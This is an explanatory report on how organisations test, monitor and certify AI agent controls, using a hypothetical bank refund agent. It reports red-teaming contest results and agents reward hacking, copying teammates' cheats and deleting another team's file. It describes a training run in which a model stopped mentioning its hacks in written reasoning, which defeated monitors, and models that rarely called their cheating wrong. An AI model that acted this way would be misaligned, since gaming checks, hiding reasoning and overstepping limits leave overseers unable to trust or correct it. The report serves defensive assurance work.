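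That model is now two years old, and later ones still do not resist every attack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a public contest in which people red-teamed 13 leading models, meaning they attacked them with permission to find their weaknesses. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the contest. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model. Dziemian (2026), writing for Gray Swan, gives fuller totals of 464 people and more than 272,000 attempts.

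"At least one success" is easy to achieve with that many attempts, and the models differed sharply in how often they failed. More capable models were not consistently more resistant. CAISI also found that attacks which beat the more resistant models tended to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A bank with little money for testing would therefore do better to reuse attacks developed against more resistant models.

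In a newer Gray Swan contest, held in November 2026 with 24 models, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. Even at 0.3%, a fraudster whose attempts were as good as the contestants' could expect to succeed about once in every 333 emails.

### Changing the model changes the rate

The bank's results also no longer apply once its supplier replaces the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent might tamper with the program that scores its work, or reach its goal by crossing a boundary it should have respected. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage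 deleted a large file that another team was still using.

On the same tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, almost 80 times as often. Models from the same supplier can differ too. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so a bank that switched from one to the other to save money would have to repeat its tests, even if its contract, prompt and tools stayed the same.

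These percentages are averages over the 25 scenarios. A model could score 8% by cheating every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23, or by cheating occasionally in all of them. The first model would be safe for most jobs but unusable for a few. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but this also prevents the bank from checking whether any scenario resembles a refund. The tracker is useful for narrowing down a list of models, but the bank then has to test the remaining ones on its own complaints.

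The effect of a written rule varies with the model as well. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Under the strictest set, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But in four of the models, a prompt against cheating increased it. A bank that adds a rule to its agent's prompt should measure the agent's behaviour before and after, because the rule may increase the behaviour it is meant to prevent.

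A rate measured on one agent may not hold for several, either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat then cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If the bank splits its refund agent into three, it has to test the three together.

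Catching the first agent that cheats may not stop others from cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. A monitor that flags a bad action but leaves it in the agents' shared records could have a high detection rate but do little to prevent further bad actions. The bank would also have to remove the flagged action from those records.

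### When an indicator improves and the problem doesn't

Some monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, which works only as long as the model writes down what it is doing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the model stopped doing this reliably. Training put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as on its answers, and words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent. Someone tracking only those words would have concluded that reward hacking had fallen sharply, but features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

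In a comparable run without that pressure on the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking were about as frequent at the end as at the beginning. This supports Google's explanation that the pressure caused the mentions to stop. But it is one small run, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

The same thing could happen to the bank's monthly report. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 unjustified refunds a month, and a monitor catches exactly those where the agent mentions in its reasoning that it is taking a shortcut. If the agent fails to mention the shortcut in 11.2% of them, the monitor raises 888 alerts. If that share rises to 36.4%, the monitor raises 636 alerts, 28% fewer, but the bank loses just as much money. The bank can protect itself by also measuring the harm directly, for example by having staff investigate a random sample of paid refunds each month, flagged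 or not. If alerts fall but the error rate in the sample doesn't, the monitor has got worse.

Asking an agent about its own behaviour is no substitute for testing the controls. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when UK AISI asked five models about their own cheating afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

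### The October 2026 practices

The US government now recommends testing of this kind. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies add that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. Practice 1.9 is to test and red-team control measures before deployment, using both people and AI systems. It allows AI attackers only where a stray action could not harm critical systems. The bank could therefore use an AI attacker on a copy of its payment system but not on the live one.

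Practice 1.9 sets no minimum detection rate, so a bank could follow it, find that its approvers catch half of the planted refunds, and still launch the agent. The agencies also recommend drills for detecting and responding to incidents, and partnerships with independent auditors and evaluators. A drill can test how quickly people respond to an alert, which a detection rate doesn't measure. If a monitor raises an alert at 2 a.m. and nobody sees it until 9 a.m., an agent paying ten $480 refunds a minute would pay out about $2 million in that time.

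The practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. An unauthorised payment can qualify. But NIST, NSA and CISA treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker directed it, so the fraudster's $480 refund would not count. A bank should test for both the agent's own errors and deceptive emails. If it copied this definition into its test plan, it might leave out the emails, which are the more likely source of loss.

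The fourth of the ten practices is to validate and secure the monitors. The bank could start by sending one known-bad call through a copy of the agent's route each morning and checking that an alert reaches the employee on duty. The bank would then find out within a day if someone had switched the monitor off, though one call a day is too few to estimate the detection rate well.

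## How far can software check controls continuously?

The auditor who arrives in July learns that 66 large refunds left the bank without approval on 12 March, about four months earlier. Software that compared each day's payments with that day's approvals could have reported them the next morning. Such a check has four parts: a requirement that software can read, a query that compares the live system with the requirement, a stored result, and an alert to someone who can fix a failure.

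Policy as code is the practice of writing rules in this form. Engineers keep the rules in files with a dated history of changes, and software applies them. The Cedar rules on AWS's gateway, for example, can block a request as it arrives. A scheduled check can't block requests, but it can detect that someone has removed a rule that blocks them.

### One check on the refund agent

Suppose the bank sends every refund request through its approval service, which releases refunds of $500 or less and holds larger ones for an employee. No other route may lead to the payments tool. In pseudocode, the check might look like this:

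```
requirement REFUND-ROUTE, version 3:
    only the approval service may connect to the payments tool

every 15 minutes:
    accounts = all cloud accounts on the bank's latest bill
    routes   = all connections to the payments tool that those accounts allow

    if any account could not be read, or routes is empty:
        result = UNKNOWN
    else if any route starts anywhere other than the approval service:
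        result = FAIL
    else:
        result = PASS

    store the result, the routes, the time and the requirement's version
    if result is not PASS, alert the engineer on duty
```

The query checks only direct connections to the payments tool, which is enough because every path from the agent to the tool ends in one. If the approval service has the only direct connection, every path goes through that service, however many other programs come before it.

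An empty list means the query has failed, since the approval service's own connection should always be on it. A check that doesn't test for this would find no forbidden routes and report a pass. A partial list is harder to notice. If a team opens a new cloud account and nobody gives the check access to it, the check will miss a direct connection from that account. The pseudocode therefore takes its list of accounts from the bill, which the cloud provider has an incentive to keep complete.

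The bank should also open a forbidden route in a copy of the system and confirm that the alert arrives. *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), from the US cloud-assessment programme FedRAMP, requires providers to treat a failure of their detection process as a vulnerability.

### Configuration drift

Checks like this one mostly look for configuration drift, which means settings have moved away from the approved state without anyone noticing. FedRAMP's definition of drift also includes changes to deployed software, privileges, running processes and availability. At the bank, a developer might open a direct connection to the payments tool while fixing an urgent fault and forget to close it. The check would report the connection within 15 minutes.

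A drift check compares the live system with an approved file, so it cannot detect a mistake in that file. If the file sets the gateway to LOG_ONLY by mistake, the live system will match it, and the check will pass every day while the gateway blocks nothing.

### The case for automation

A daily comparison of the ledger with the approvals covers every refund, rather than a random sample of 60, and takes little work to repeat once someone has written the code. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) notes that many cloud services with effective automation don't need sampling. FedRAMP's earlier *20x Key Security Indicators* (2025) argued that automated checks could do most of the security assessment of a simple cloud-based service.

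Automation also makes evidence less selective. A manager who knows that an audit is coming can tidy the settings the week before and choose which screenshots to show. Results stored every day of the year include the days when the control failed, provided that the people who run the control can't delete those results. FedRAMP (2026) listed an end to the rush to complete paperwork just before an audit as one benefit of a pilot that ended in March 2026. The organisation still decides which checks to write and what counts as a failure, so some selection remains.

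### What a pass establishes

A passing check shows that software read a setting at a stated time and that the setting met the written requirement. Several other conclusions a manager might draw from a green dashboard need other evidence.

| Control | What a check can confirm | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval limit | The hold applies to refunds above $500 | Whether $500 is the right limit, given the fraudster's $480 claims |
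| Email filter | The filter is on and set to block | How many harmful emails it misses |
| Payment log | Logging is on, and today's entries exist | Whether entries are missing, unless another check compares the log with the ledger |
| Human approval | Each approver was on the authorised list that day | Whether the approver read the request |

The route check would have passed all day on 12 March, because every route still led through the approval service. The fault was in another setting, which released a refund after ten minutes without a response. A second check could read that setting, but somebody would have had to think of it beforehand. Comparing payments with approvals would have caught the 66 refunds without anyone foreseeing the cause, because it tests the outcome the bank cares about. A bank that can run only a few checks should probably start with that comparison.

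FedRAMP's rules make a similar distinction. A provider that relies on a firewall must first show assessors that the blocking rules are in place, and then that the firewall is blocking traffic, for example with counts of blocked and unblocked traffic. The second kind of evidence is better, but these counts don't show how much harmful traffic got through. To measure that, the bank has to send known attacks through the firewall.

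### An hour between two checks

Suppose the bank checks the hold on large refunds at 3 a.m. every day. An engineer switches the hold off at 2 p.m. to clear a backlog and restores it at 3 p.m. The checks before and after both pass, and the dashboard shows 100% compliance for the year.

On an ordinary day, about three large refunds would go out unapproved in that hour. If the fraudster had found a way to deceive the agent and obtained ten $900 refunds a minute, the bank would lose $540,000 over the same hour.

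If the check ran at a random time each day, it would have a 1 in 24 chance, or about 4%, of falling within that hour. Random timing would also let the bank limit how long the hold could have been off over the whole period. If all 181 daily checks from January to June passed, the calculation used for a clean sample of refunds would give a 95% upper bound of about 1.6% of the time, which is still about 71 hours. Checks at 3 a.m. every day support no such bound, because they never test the hold in the afternoon.

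Checking every 15 minutes would catch any hour-long gap. The cloud provider's log of changes can also trigger a check whenever someone edits the setting, so that even a one-minute gap is recorded. This depends on the log staying on, which also needs checking. Software can also restore the approved setting automatically. That suits a forgotten test connection, but it could do damage if the software reconnected the payments tool after an engineer had deliberately cut it off during an attack.

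### The FINOS pipeline

A check that runs after launch finds a mistake only once customers' money is exposed to it. FINOS's *Governance as Code* describes a pipeline that starts earlier, built from several of the foundation's open-source projects. Applied to the refund agent, it would work roughly like this:

1. The bank chooses risks and mitigations from the FINOS catalogue, such as RI-24 on agents that exceed their authority and MI-18 on least privilege.
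2. Its architects describe the system in CALM, the Common Architecture Language Model. The file lists the components and the connections between them, with the relevant controls attached to each.
3. Each time developers build a new version, software compares it with the policy and stops the release if a control is missing. This is the build-time gate.
4. Once the agent is live, Common Cloud Controls cover the cloud services beneath it. Fluxnova, a program that runs business processes in a fixed order, stops at the points where a person must sign off.
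5. Monitoring tools record traces of each step, so that staff can reconstruct how the agent came to pay a refund.

The second step is needed because a developer could pass the gate and then add a connection by hand in the cloud provider's console. FINOS's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a reply to a Financial Stability Board consultation, warns that deployed systems frequently diverge from their approved designs, and that AI systems which write code make this worse. To detect such differences, a bank can keep each approved CALM version and compare the live system with it. FINOS adds that developers who reuse an approved design get permission to deploy much faster, which gives them a reason to keep the file accurate.

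FINOS demonstrated the pipeline in London in 2026 with an invented loan-approval service. According to FINOS's *From AI Principles to Executable Governance* (2026), separate agents extracted data from documents, looked for fraud, reviewed compliance and scored credit risk. The system approved low-risk applications automatically and sent an application to a human reviewer if an agent reported a high risk score or low confidence. It also recorded each decision and tracked each agent's costs.

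FINOS calls this demonstration a proof of concept that is "only the beginning". It showed that the parts can be connected and that a human sign-off written in a policy can also be a step in running software. FINOS's account gives no figures for how often the reviewers caught a bad loan, or for how the agents behaved under attack. The routing rule also has a weakness that the refund limit avoids, because it relies on a risk score and a confidence level from an agent, whereas the refund limit relies on an amount that the payment system can read. An applicant who deceived the agent into reporting low risk and high confidence might avoid human review.

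### OSCAL

The bank's check stores its results in a format its engineers chose, which an auditor's or customer's software may not be able to read. NIST developed the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) as a common format. According to ExecutiveGov, it can represent control catalogues, baselines (selected sets of controls), system security plans, and assessment plans and results. A program could then follow one control from the catalogue to the bank's description of it, and then to the latest test.

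In OSCAL, an activity in an assessment plan is one the assessor intends to perform, while an activity in the results is one the assessor did perform, according to NIST's *XML Definitions*. But the format can't guarantee that a results entry is true. An assessor could file a well-formed record of trying to push through an unapproved $900 refund without ever having tried.

Michaela Iorga, who directs NIST's OSCAL programme, told a conference that the design goals included compressing "months of audit into minutes" and removing bias and human error, as MeriTalk reported. The record so far is mixed. The OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026) reports that FedRAMP received its first OSCAL submissions in 2022, shut down its own OSCAL work in 2025 and left the format to industry in 2026. Users told the foundation that OSCAL is technically viable but too complex, very hard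 to adopt and short of tools. They valued its flexibility but found that it creates ambiguity, which is a problem for a format meant to let different organisations' programs read one another's data.

OSCAL is still in active development. NIST (2025) published a draft paper on OSCAL's future in December 2025, and SourceForge (2025) lists version 1.2.1 as the latest release. But FedRAMP's current rules require files that match its own, lighter templates. In *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026), FedRAMP named the OSCAL Foundation as a partner for companies moving off paper documents, but declined to dictate how such partners should structure their materials.

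### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP's older path, Rev5, relies on SP 800-53 controls and long written accounts of how a provider meets them. Its newer path, 20x, began as a pilot in 2025. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025) describes 20x as replacing the traditional controls with Key Security Indicators, and static documents with automated evidence. Each indicator states an outcome, such as that providers use automation to manage their configurations and keep reviewing them for drift (FedRAMP, *Key Security Indicators*, 2026).

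FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) reported in May that the number of indicators had fallen from 60 to 46. The work has not shrunk in proportion, because ten of the 14 removed indicators became ordinary rules, and more than 150 such rules apply in addition to the indicators.

The pilot stage is over for most services. FedRAMP opened 20x widely in June and set 11 June 2027 as the last day for new Rev5 applications (*Propelling Change*, 2026). Providers now apply for one of four classes, A to D. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that Perplexity, an AI company, became the first to hold a full 20x certification in Class C, which is closest to the old "moderate" level. The requirements for a Class D pilot were still out for comment in October (FedRAMP announcements, 2026).

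A Class C provider must have at least two automated methods of checking each indicator, and an independent assessor must examine all of them every year. FedRAMP (2026) also requires six months of stored results, though a new applicant that lacks them can promise to collect them. The provider must check its machine-based resources at least every three days, under a rule that becomes mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. A provider that checked only every three days would have about a 1.4% chance of noticing a setting that was off for one hour.

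Some indicators are poorly suited to automated checks, such as whether providers persistently review and demonstrate executive support for security. Software can confirm that a meeting took place and that the minutes name the chief executive, but a company could pass both checks even if the executive never read the meeting papers.

FedRAMP requires assessors to examine the protections themselves, including the code where appropriate, and not just documents or screenshots. The pilot's rules, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, more specifically required assessors to test whether the provider's checks were effective and complete, and whether they covered every listed resource. In the second pilot, which drew 14 qualifying submissions, reviews went faster when assessors had read the checking code and the provider had clearly defined what counts as a failure. But assessors were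 unsure how deeply to test, so they may have examined two services with the same certificate quite differently.

FedRAMP credits the pilot with freeing security teams from "checkbox compliance". But *FedRAMP NTC 0014 New Rules New Expectations for Cloud Service Providers*, from Coalfire, a firm that sells compliance services, reports that critics of the new vulnerability rules worry companies will rush to meet automation and reporting requirements without becoming much more secure. The pilot's results can't settle this, because they concern the speed and quality of reviews. Comparing security incidents at 20x and Rev5 services would be more informative, once enough services have held the new certification for long enough.

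### AI systems as assessors

A fixed query can match amounts and dates, but it can't judge whether an employee's note shows that she compared a refund with the customer's transactions. A language model can read the notes for all 12,000 refunds. NIST expects that OSCAL will work with AI agents for "autonomous risk reasoning and continuous assurance".

Collecting evidence is a separate task from judging it. If a model claims that approval 4417 covers a certain refund, ordinary software can look up the number and check whether the record exists and the amounts match. There is no such simple test for a model's judgement that the employee's review was adequate, and the model may judge the same review note differently on another day.

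The bank can't use error rates from tests of models that approve requests or watch for cheating, because neither job is an audit. To measure the error rate itself, the bank could ask experienced staff to agree on the right answer for 200 approvals, half of them improper, and then run the model on each approval several times.

Suppose 120 of the 12,000 approvals were improper, and the model correctly classifies 95% of the improper approvals and 95% of the proper ones. It would flag 114 improper approvals and 594 proper ones. About five of every six flags would be wrong, so they would be poor verdicts. They would still be very useful for choosing what people read, since staff would find 95% of the improper approvals by reading 708 approvals instead of 12,000.

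That estimate assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of the agent's, which is doubtful if both run on the same model. Suppose the agent pays 100 refunds a month that the bank doesn't owe, and an independent checker would catch 90 of them. If 60 of the 100 come from a misreading of the refund policy that the checker shares, it will approve all 60. It catches 90% of the other 40, so it misses 64 in total. The bank's report would show the agent and the checker agreeing on most refunds, which could easily be falsely reassuring.

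A checker can also share the agent's inputs. If it reads the fraudster's email as evidence, the email can contain instructions for the checker too. If it relies on the agent's explanation of its reasoning, any errors in that explanation carry over to the check. FINOS advised the Financial Stability Board to ask for records of decisions and actions instead of logs of the model's reasoning.

Checks written in ordinary code can also share omissions. An AI system that writes both the bank's cloud settings and the check on them might leave the same account out of both. Two automated methods that read the same incomplete inventory would meet the number of methods FedRAMP requires, but both would miss any server the inventory leaves out.

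The bank can reduce the overlap by giving the checker the ledger and the customer's transactions instead of the agent's summary, and by using another supplier's model. But models from different suppliers can still make the same mistakes, so the bank should run both models on the 100 improper approvals in its test set and count how many get past both.

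## What do certificates and outside reviews establish?

The bank can run these tests on its own agent, but outsiders can't. A chain of shops that is thinking of letting the agent handle its refunds will probably ask for a certificate or an auditor's report instead. Four questions help the chain judge such a document:

- What was in scope? A certificate for the bank's mobile app doesn't cover the refund agent, even though it has the same bank's name on it.
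- What period does it cover? An assessor who looked only at 30 June would have missed the outage of 12 March.
- What did the assessor test, and what did they only read? An assessor may have read the bank's approval policy without ever trying to get a $900 refund past it.
- Who paid, and who judged? The company under assessment usually pays, so it matters whether the assessor can afford to fail a client and whether anyone checks the assessor's work.

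### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. According to Schellman, an audit firm, the security domain involves adversarial testing, access controls, monitoring and safeguards against prompt injection. The fraudster's email to the bank falls under security. A refund the agent pays because it misread the policy falls under reliability, and the logs that would let staff reconstruct the payment fall under accountability. The society domain covers catastrophic misuse, such as help with cyber-attacks, and has little to do with refunds.

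The standard includes some requirements that an assessor can test and others that an assessor can check only by reading documents. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* describes the society controls as requirements to "implement or document" guardrails, so a company might meet them with a document. The accountability controls include a transparency policy and technical descriptions of the company's main systems. These are reasonable requirements, but the shop chain would learn more from the attacks.

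Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a guest from Schellman, describes thousands of simulated attacks on each agent. It presents this as a reason the certificate can't become a cheap commodity, since an agent either passes the attacks or it doesn't. Such testing is an advantage over a standard that only requires a company to have a testing policy. But whether an agent passes depends on how many attacks may succeed. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against even the most resistant model. If AIUC's attacks were as good as the contestants', about nine in 3,000 would succeed against that model, so a rule that no attack may succeed would fail practically every agent. A rule that allows some successes is more realistic, but then the chain needs to include how many it allows and what the successful attacks achieved.

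If the refund agent did resist all 3,000 attacks, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.1%, much lower than any bound the bank could get from 60 refunds. Like any detection rate, this bound would apply only to attacks like those in the test.

An auditor examines the company once a year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter in between. Quarterly testing suits agents because suppliers often change models. If the bank's supplier replaced the model the day after a test, the new model could make 3,000,000 tool calls and request about 6,000 large refunds before the next test. With annual testing, it could make four times as many of each. The first certificate may rest on a much shorter history. CompliancePoint estimates that an organisation with AI governance already in place may obtain one in 5 to 10 weeks. That is too short to watch a control operate for six months,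 although an auditor could review older records.

The standard also changes every few months. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) reports that a January revision clarified existing requirements and added controls for voice agents. CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026* reports that AIUC updated or added 14 requirements and 23 controls on 15 April, with more attention to approved interfaces, verified identities, logged actions and the monitoring of third parties. Several of these matter a great deal for an agent that moves money. A company certified in March and one certified in May may therefore have met rather different standards, so the shop chain should ask which version applied.

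### The insurer's stake

AIUC wrote the standard and runs the quarterly tests. Schellman (2026) announced on 3 February that it had become the first authorised auditor, so a second firm does the annual audit. This separation is useful, but AIUC decides who may audit, and an auditor who accepted AIUC's results without repeating any tests would be vouching for AIUC's own work. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in a reference site on software quality, includes the standard because the topic matters but warns that the standard is one small company's commercial initiative.

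AIUC uses insurance to address the usual worry about paid assessors. Its certificate is linked to cover through Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, and Zeno.FM's podcast argues that a tester whose tests back an insurance policy has "skin in the game". If a bad agent passes, an insurer pays for the losses, while an ordinary auditor still collects a fee and may never hear of them.

How well this works depends on the amounts involved. Suppose, with invented figures, that AIUC earns $50,000 by certifying a doubtful agent, and that the flaws it overlooks add a 2% chance of a $1 million claim. The expected cost is $20,000, so AIUC still profits from selling the certificate. It would expect to lose money only if the added chance exceeded 5%. AIUC also may not pay the claim itself. If underwriters at Lloyd's pay it, AIUC risks losing their goodwill and future business, which is a weaker deterrent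 than paying the claim but still a significant one for a start-up.

An insurer also cares only about the losses it covers. If the refund agent turned down badly spelled complaints more often than polished ones, customers would lose money but the insurer probably wouldn't. An insurer can respond to a risky agent by raising the premium, which protects the insurer but gives the shop chain no information. The argument doesn't apply to a company that takes the certificate without the policy.

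The best argument for linking certificates to insurance is that insurers' claims records could eventually begin to show whether the controls reduce harm. Hardly anyone else has a reason to gather data on losses from hundreds of companies' agents. AIUC's insurers could compare losses at certified and uncertified companies, adjusting for the fact that careful companies are more likely to seek certificates. The standard launched in 2025, so insurers have had little time to collect the claims this would require.

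### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management of AI

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system: its policies, risk assessments, responsibilities, monitoring and procedures for fixing problems. The certifier normally reads the documents first and judges whether the organisation is ready, then examines whether people follow them. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year. An accreditation body checks the certifiers, and a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what they must know about AI. AIUC-1 has no comparable outside check on AIUC.

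At the bank, the certifier would ask who is accountable for the refund agent, how the bank assessed its risks, and which of the standard's 38 controls the bank had adopted and why. The certifier would look for evidence supporting the answers, but would not normally attack the agent or check 12,000 refunds against their approvals.

The standard also doesn't set the bank's limits. If managers raised the approval threshold from $500 to $5,000 after a proper assessment that senior staff signed, the bank could keep its certificate. The shop chain would see the same certificate, though employees would review far fewer refunds. The certifier also may not closely examine every system in the certificate's scope. If the certificate covers 20 AI systems and the certifier looks closely at five chosen at random, there is a 75% chance that the refund agent isn't among them.

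The certificate is still useful, because an attack test shows only how the agent behaved this quarter. It doesn't show whether the bank will notice when the supplier updates the model and act on it. After the March outage, an ISO auditor would ask whether the bank found the cause, corrected it, and checked for the same fault elsewhere. A bank that handles failures well is likely to have safer agents over several years than one that passed a good test once. A cautious shop chain would want both the certificate and the attack test.

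### SOC 2 without a common AI baseline

A SOC 2 Type 2 report comes closer to a real test of controls. Its weakness for agents is that the company chooses its own controls to meet broad criteria on matters such as access and system changes. None of the current criteria requires a defence against prompt injection.

Suppose the shop chain compares two suppliers of refund agents. The first lists a monthly prompt-injection test among its controls, and the auditor finds that it skipped the test in April. The second lists nothing about prompt injection. The auditor reports a deviation for the first supplier and none for the second. A reader who compares opinions and counts deviations will wrongly choose the second, even though only the first is known to have tested for the attack at all. Companies also have an incentive to list fewer controls.

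The AICPA's planned revision of the criteria should narrow the gap but may not close it. SOC 2's explanatory points are examples of how a company might meet a criterion, and a company doesn't have to follow all of them.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company sells or starts to use a high-risk AI system. That sounds like an outside inspection. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, it is a procedure called internal control, which the provider carries out itself. The provider does three things:

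1. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the system's technical documentation to see whether the system complies.
3. It verifies that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after launch match that documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. Some biometric systems need to be assessed by an independent body. AI in products such as medical devices follows the rules for those products, which often involve an independent assessment too.

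The refund agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, because deciding on refunds isn't a listed use. An agent that judged whether individuals were creditworthy would be high-risk. If the bank built one for its own use, the bank would count as the provider and would assess itself. The answer to the fourth question would then be that the same company pays for the assessment, does the testing and judges the results.

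One argument for relying on providers' declarations is that there are too few qualified inspectors to examine every hiring tool in Europe. Another is that false declarations can be punished. Authorities can demand the documentation and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching its duties. But the threat of a fine is effective only if an authority investigates, and it will often do so after something has gone wrong.

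These duties are not yet in force. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A supplier who claims today that its credit agent is "EU AI Act compliant" as a high-risk system has at most prepared early for these duties.

| | In scope | Period | Tested or read | Who judges |
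|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | An agent and the controls around it | Annual audit, quarterly retests | Both, including simulated attacks | An auditor whom AIUC has authorised; AIUC runs the retests |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management of AI | Usually three years, with annual surveillance | Mostly records and interviews, with samples of practice | A certifier, under an accreditation body |
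| SOC 2 Type 2 | The controls that the company lists | Often 6 to 12 months | Samples of how the listed controls operated | An independent accountant |
| EU internal control | One high-risk system | Before launch, and again after a substantial change | The provider's choice, recorded in its documentation | The provider |

In the first three cases, the company under assessment usually pays whoever judges it.

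### The Delve affair

These four answers are reliable only if the document that contains them is honest. In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy reported concerns among accountants about fast, cheap SOC 2 reports. Companies that sell compliance software often steer customers to a network of audit firms, and a few firms with few examiners can end up signing many reports. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman who sits on the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, described reports that were identical except for the client's logo. Schellman competes with the cheap firms, so O'Brien has an interest in the complaint, but the arithmetic supports it. If three examiners sign 300 reports a year, each report gets about two and a half working days, which isn't long enough to trace many refunds from the ledger to the approval log.

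A month later, the anonymous group DeepDelver (2026) made far more serious accusations in *Delve*. It alleged that Delve, a start-up that sold software to automate compliance, produced fake evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them, and relied on firms that signed whatever they received. Y Combinator, a well-known investor in start-ups, had backed Delve, which had raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million. Delve has disputed parts of the claims, according to the Workplace Privacy Report, a law blog.

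The group describes itself as former customers who shared information with each other. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, it found from a leaked internal spreadsheet that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. The group also said that none of the 259 Type 2 reports recorded a security incident.

Neither number proves fabrication. Reports on similar start-ups that use the same software will legitimately share a lot of wording, some of which comes from the AICPA's own criteria. Identical test results would be much harder to explain than identical descriptions of passwords. The accusation that someone wrote the conclusions before the auditor had seen any evidence is more serious, and shared wording can't prove or disprove it.

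The absence of incidents at all 259 companies is suspicious, but how suspicious depends on how common incidents are, which no outsider knows. If each company had a 5% chance of an incident serious enough to record, the chance that none had any would be about one in 600,000. If each had a 1% chance, which is conceivable for tiny firms over three months, the chance would be about 7%.

A single customer would have had trouble noticing any of this, because each buyer sees one supplier's report and would need several to recognize a template. The reports also included a scope, a period, a list of tests and the name of an auditor, so a buyer who asked the four questions would have found an answer to each, but those answers were false if the allegations are true.

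*SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* divides responsibility for catching such a problem among the AICPA, the state boards that govern individual accountants, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which steps in when public companies are affected. It is much less clear who checks the reports that private companies use to win contracts. US accounting firms undergo peer review, normally every three years, in which another firm examines some of their work. If a firm had signed 900 reports in that time and the reviewer read five, the reviewer would see about 0.6% of them. Five would be enough to reveal a template, but only if the reviewer compared them with each other.

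The quickest known consequence came from an investor, Y Combinator. It asked Delve to leave its programme hours after a second anonymous post accused the company of taking another start-up's software, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*. That was a business decision and isn't evidence about the audits. The AICPA's revision of the SOC 2 criteria wouldn't help much either, because an auditor who skips the tests now will still skip them after the revision.

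IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications Delve's customers received were flawed, liability may fall on the companies that relied on them. The shop chain can protect itself with little effort by looking up the audit firm's licence, contacting the firm at an address that didn't come from the supplier, and asking how many SOC 2 reports it signed last year and with how many staff. It can also ask for the evidence behind one test that it chooses. A supplier with a real audit file can produce, within a day or two, the 60 refunds that the auditor sampled.

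### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers who don't sell certificates can be blunter. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough to use. These reviews are among the few published cases where outsiders examined a company's safety argument with access to private material, though they don't concern a bank's refund agent.

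Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or tendencies that their developers did not intend. Its reasons are that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Monitoring and other safeguards, it adds, would probably limit the damage from some kinds of severe, unnoticed misalignment. The report also lists weaknesses in this case, such as the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. It includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, but this review is hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

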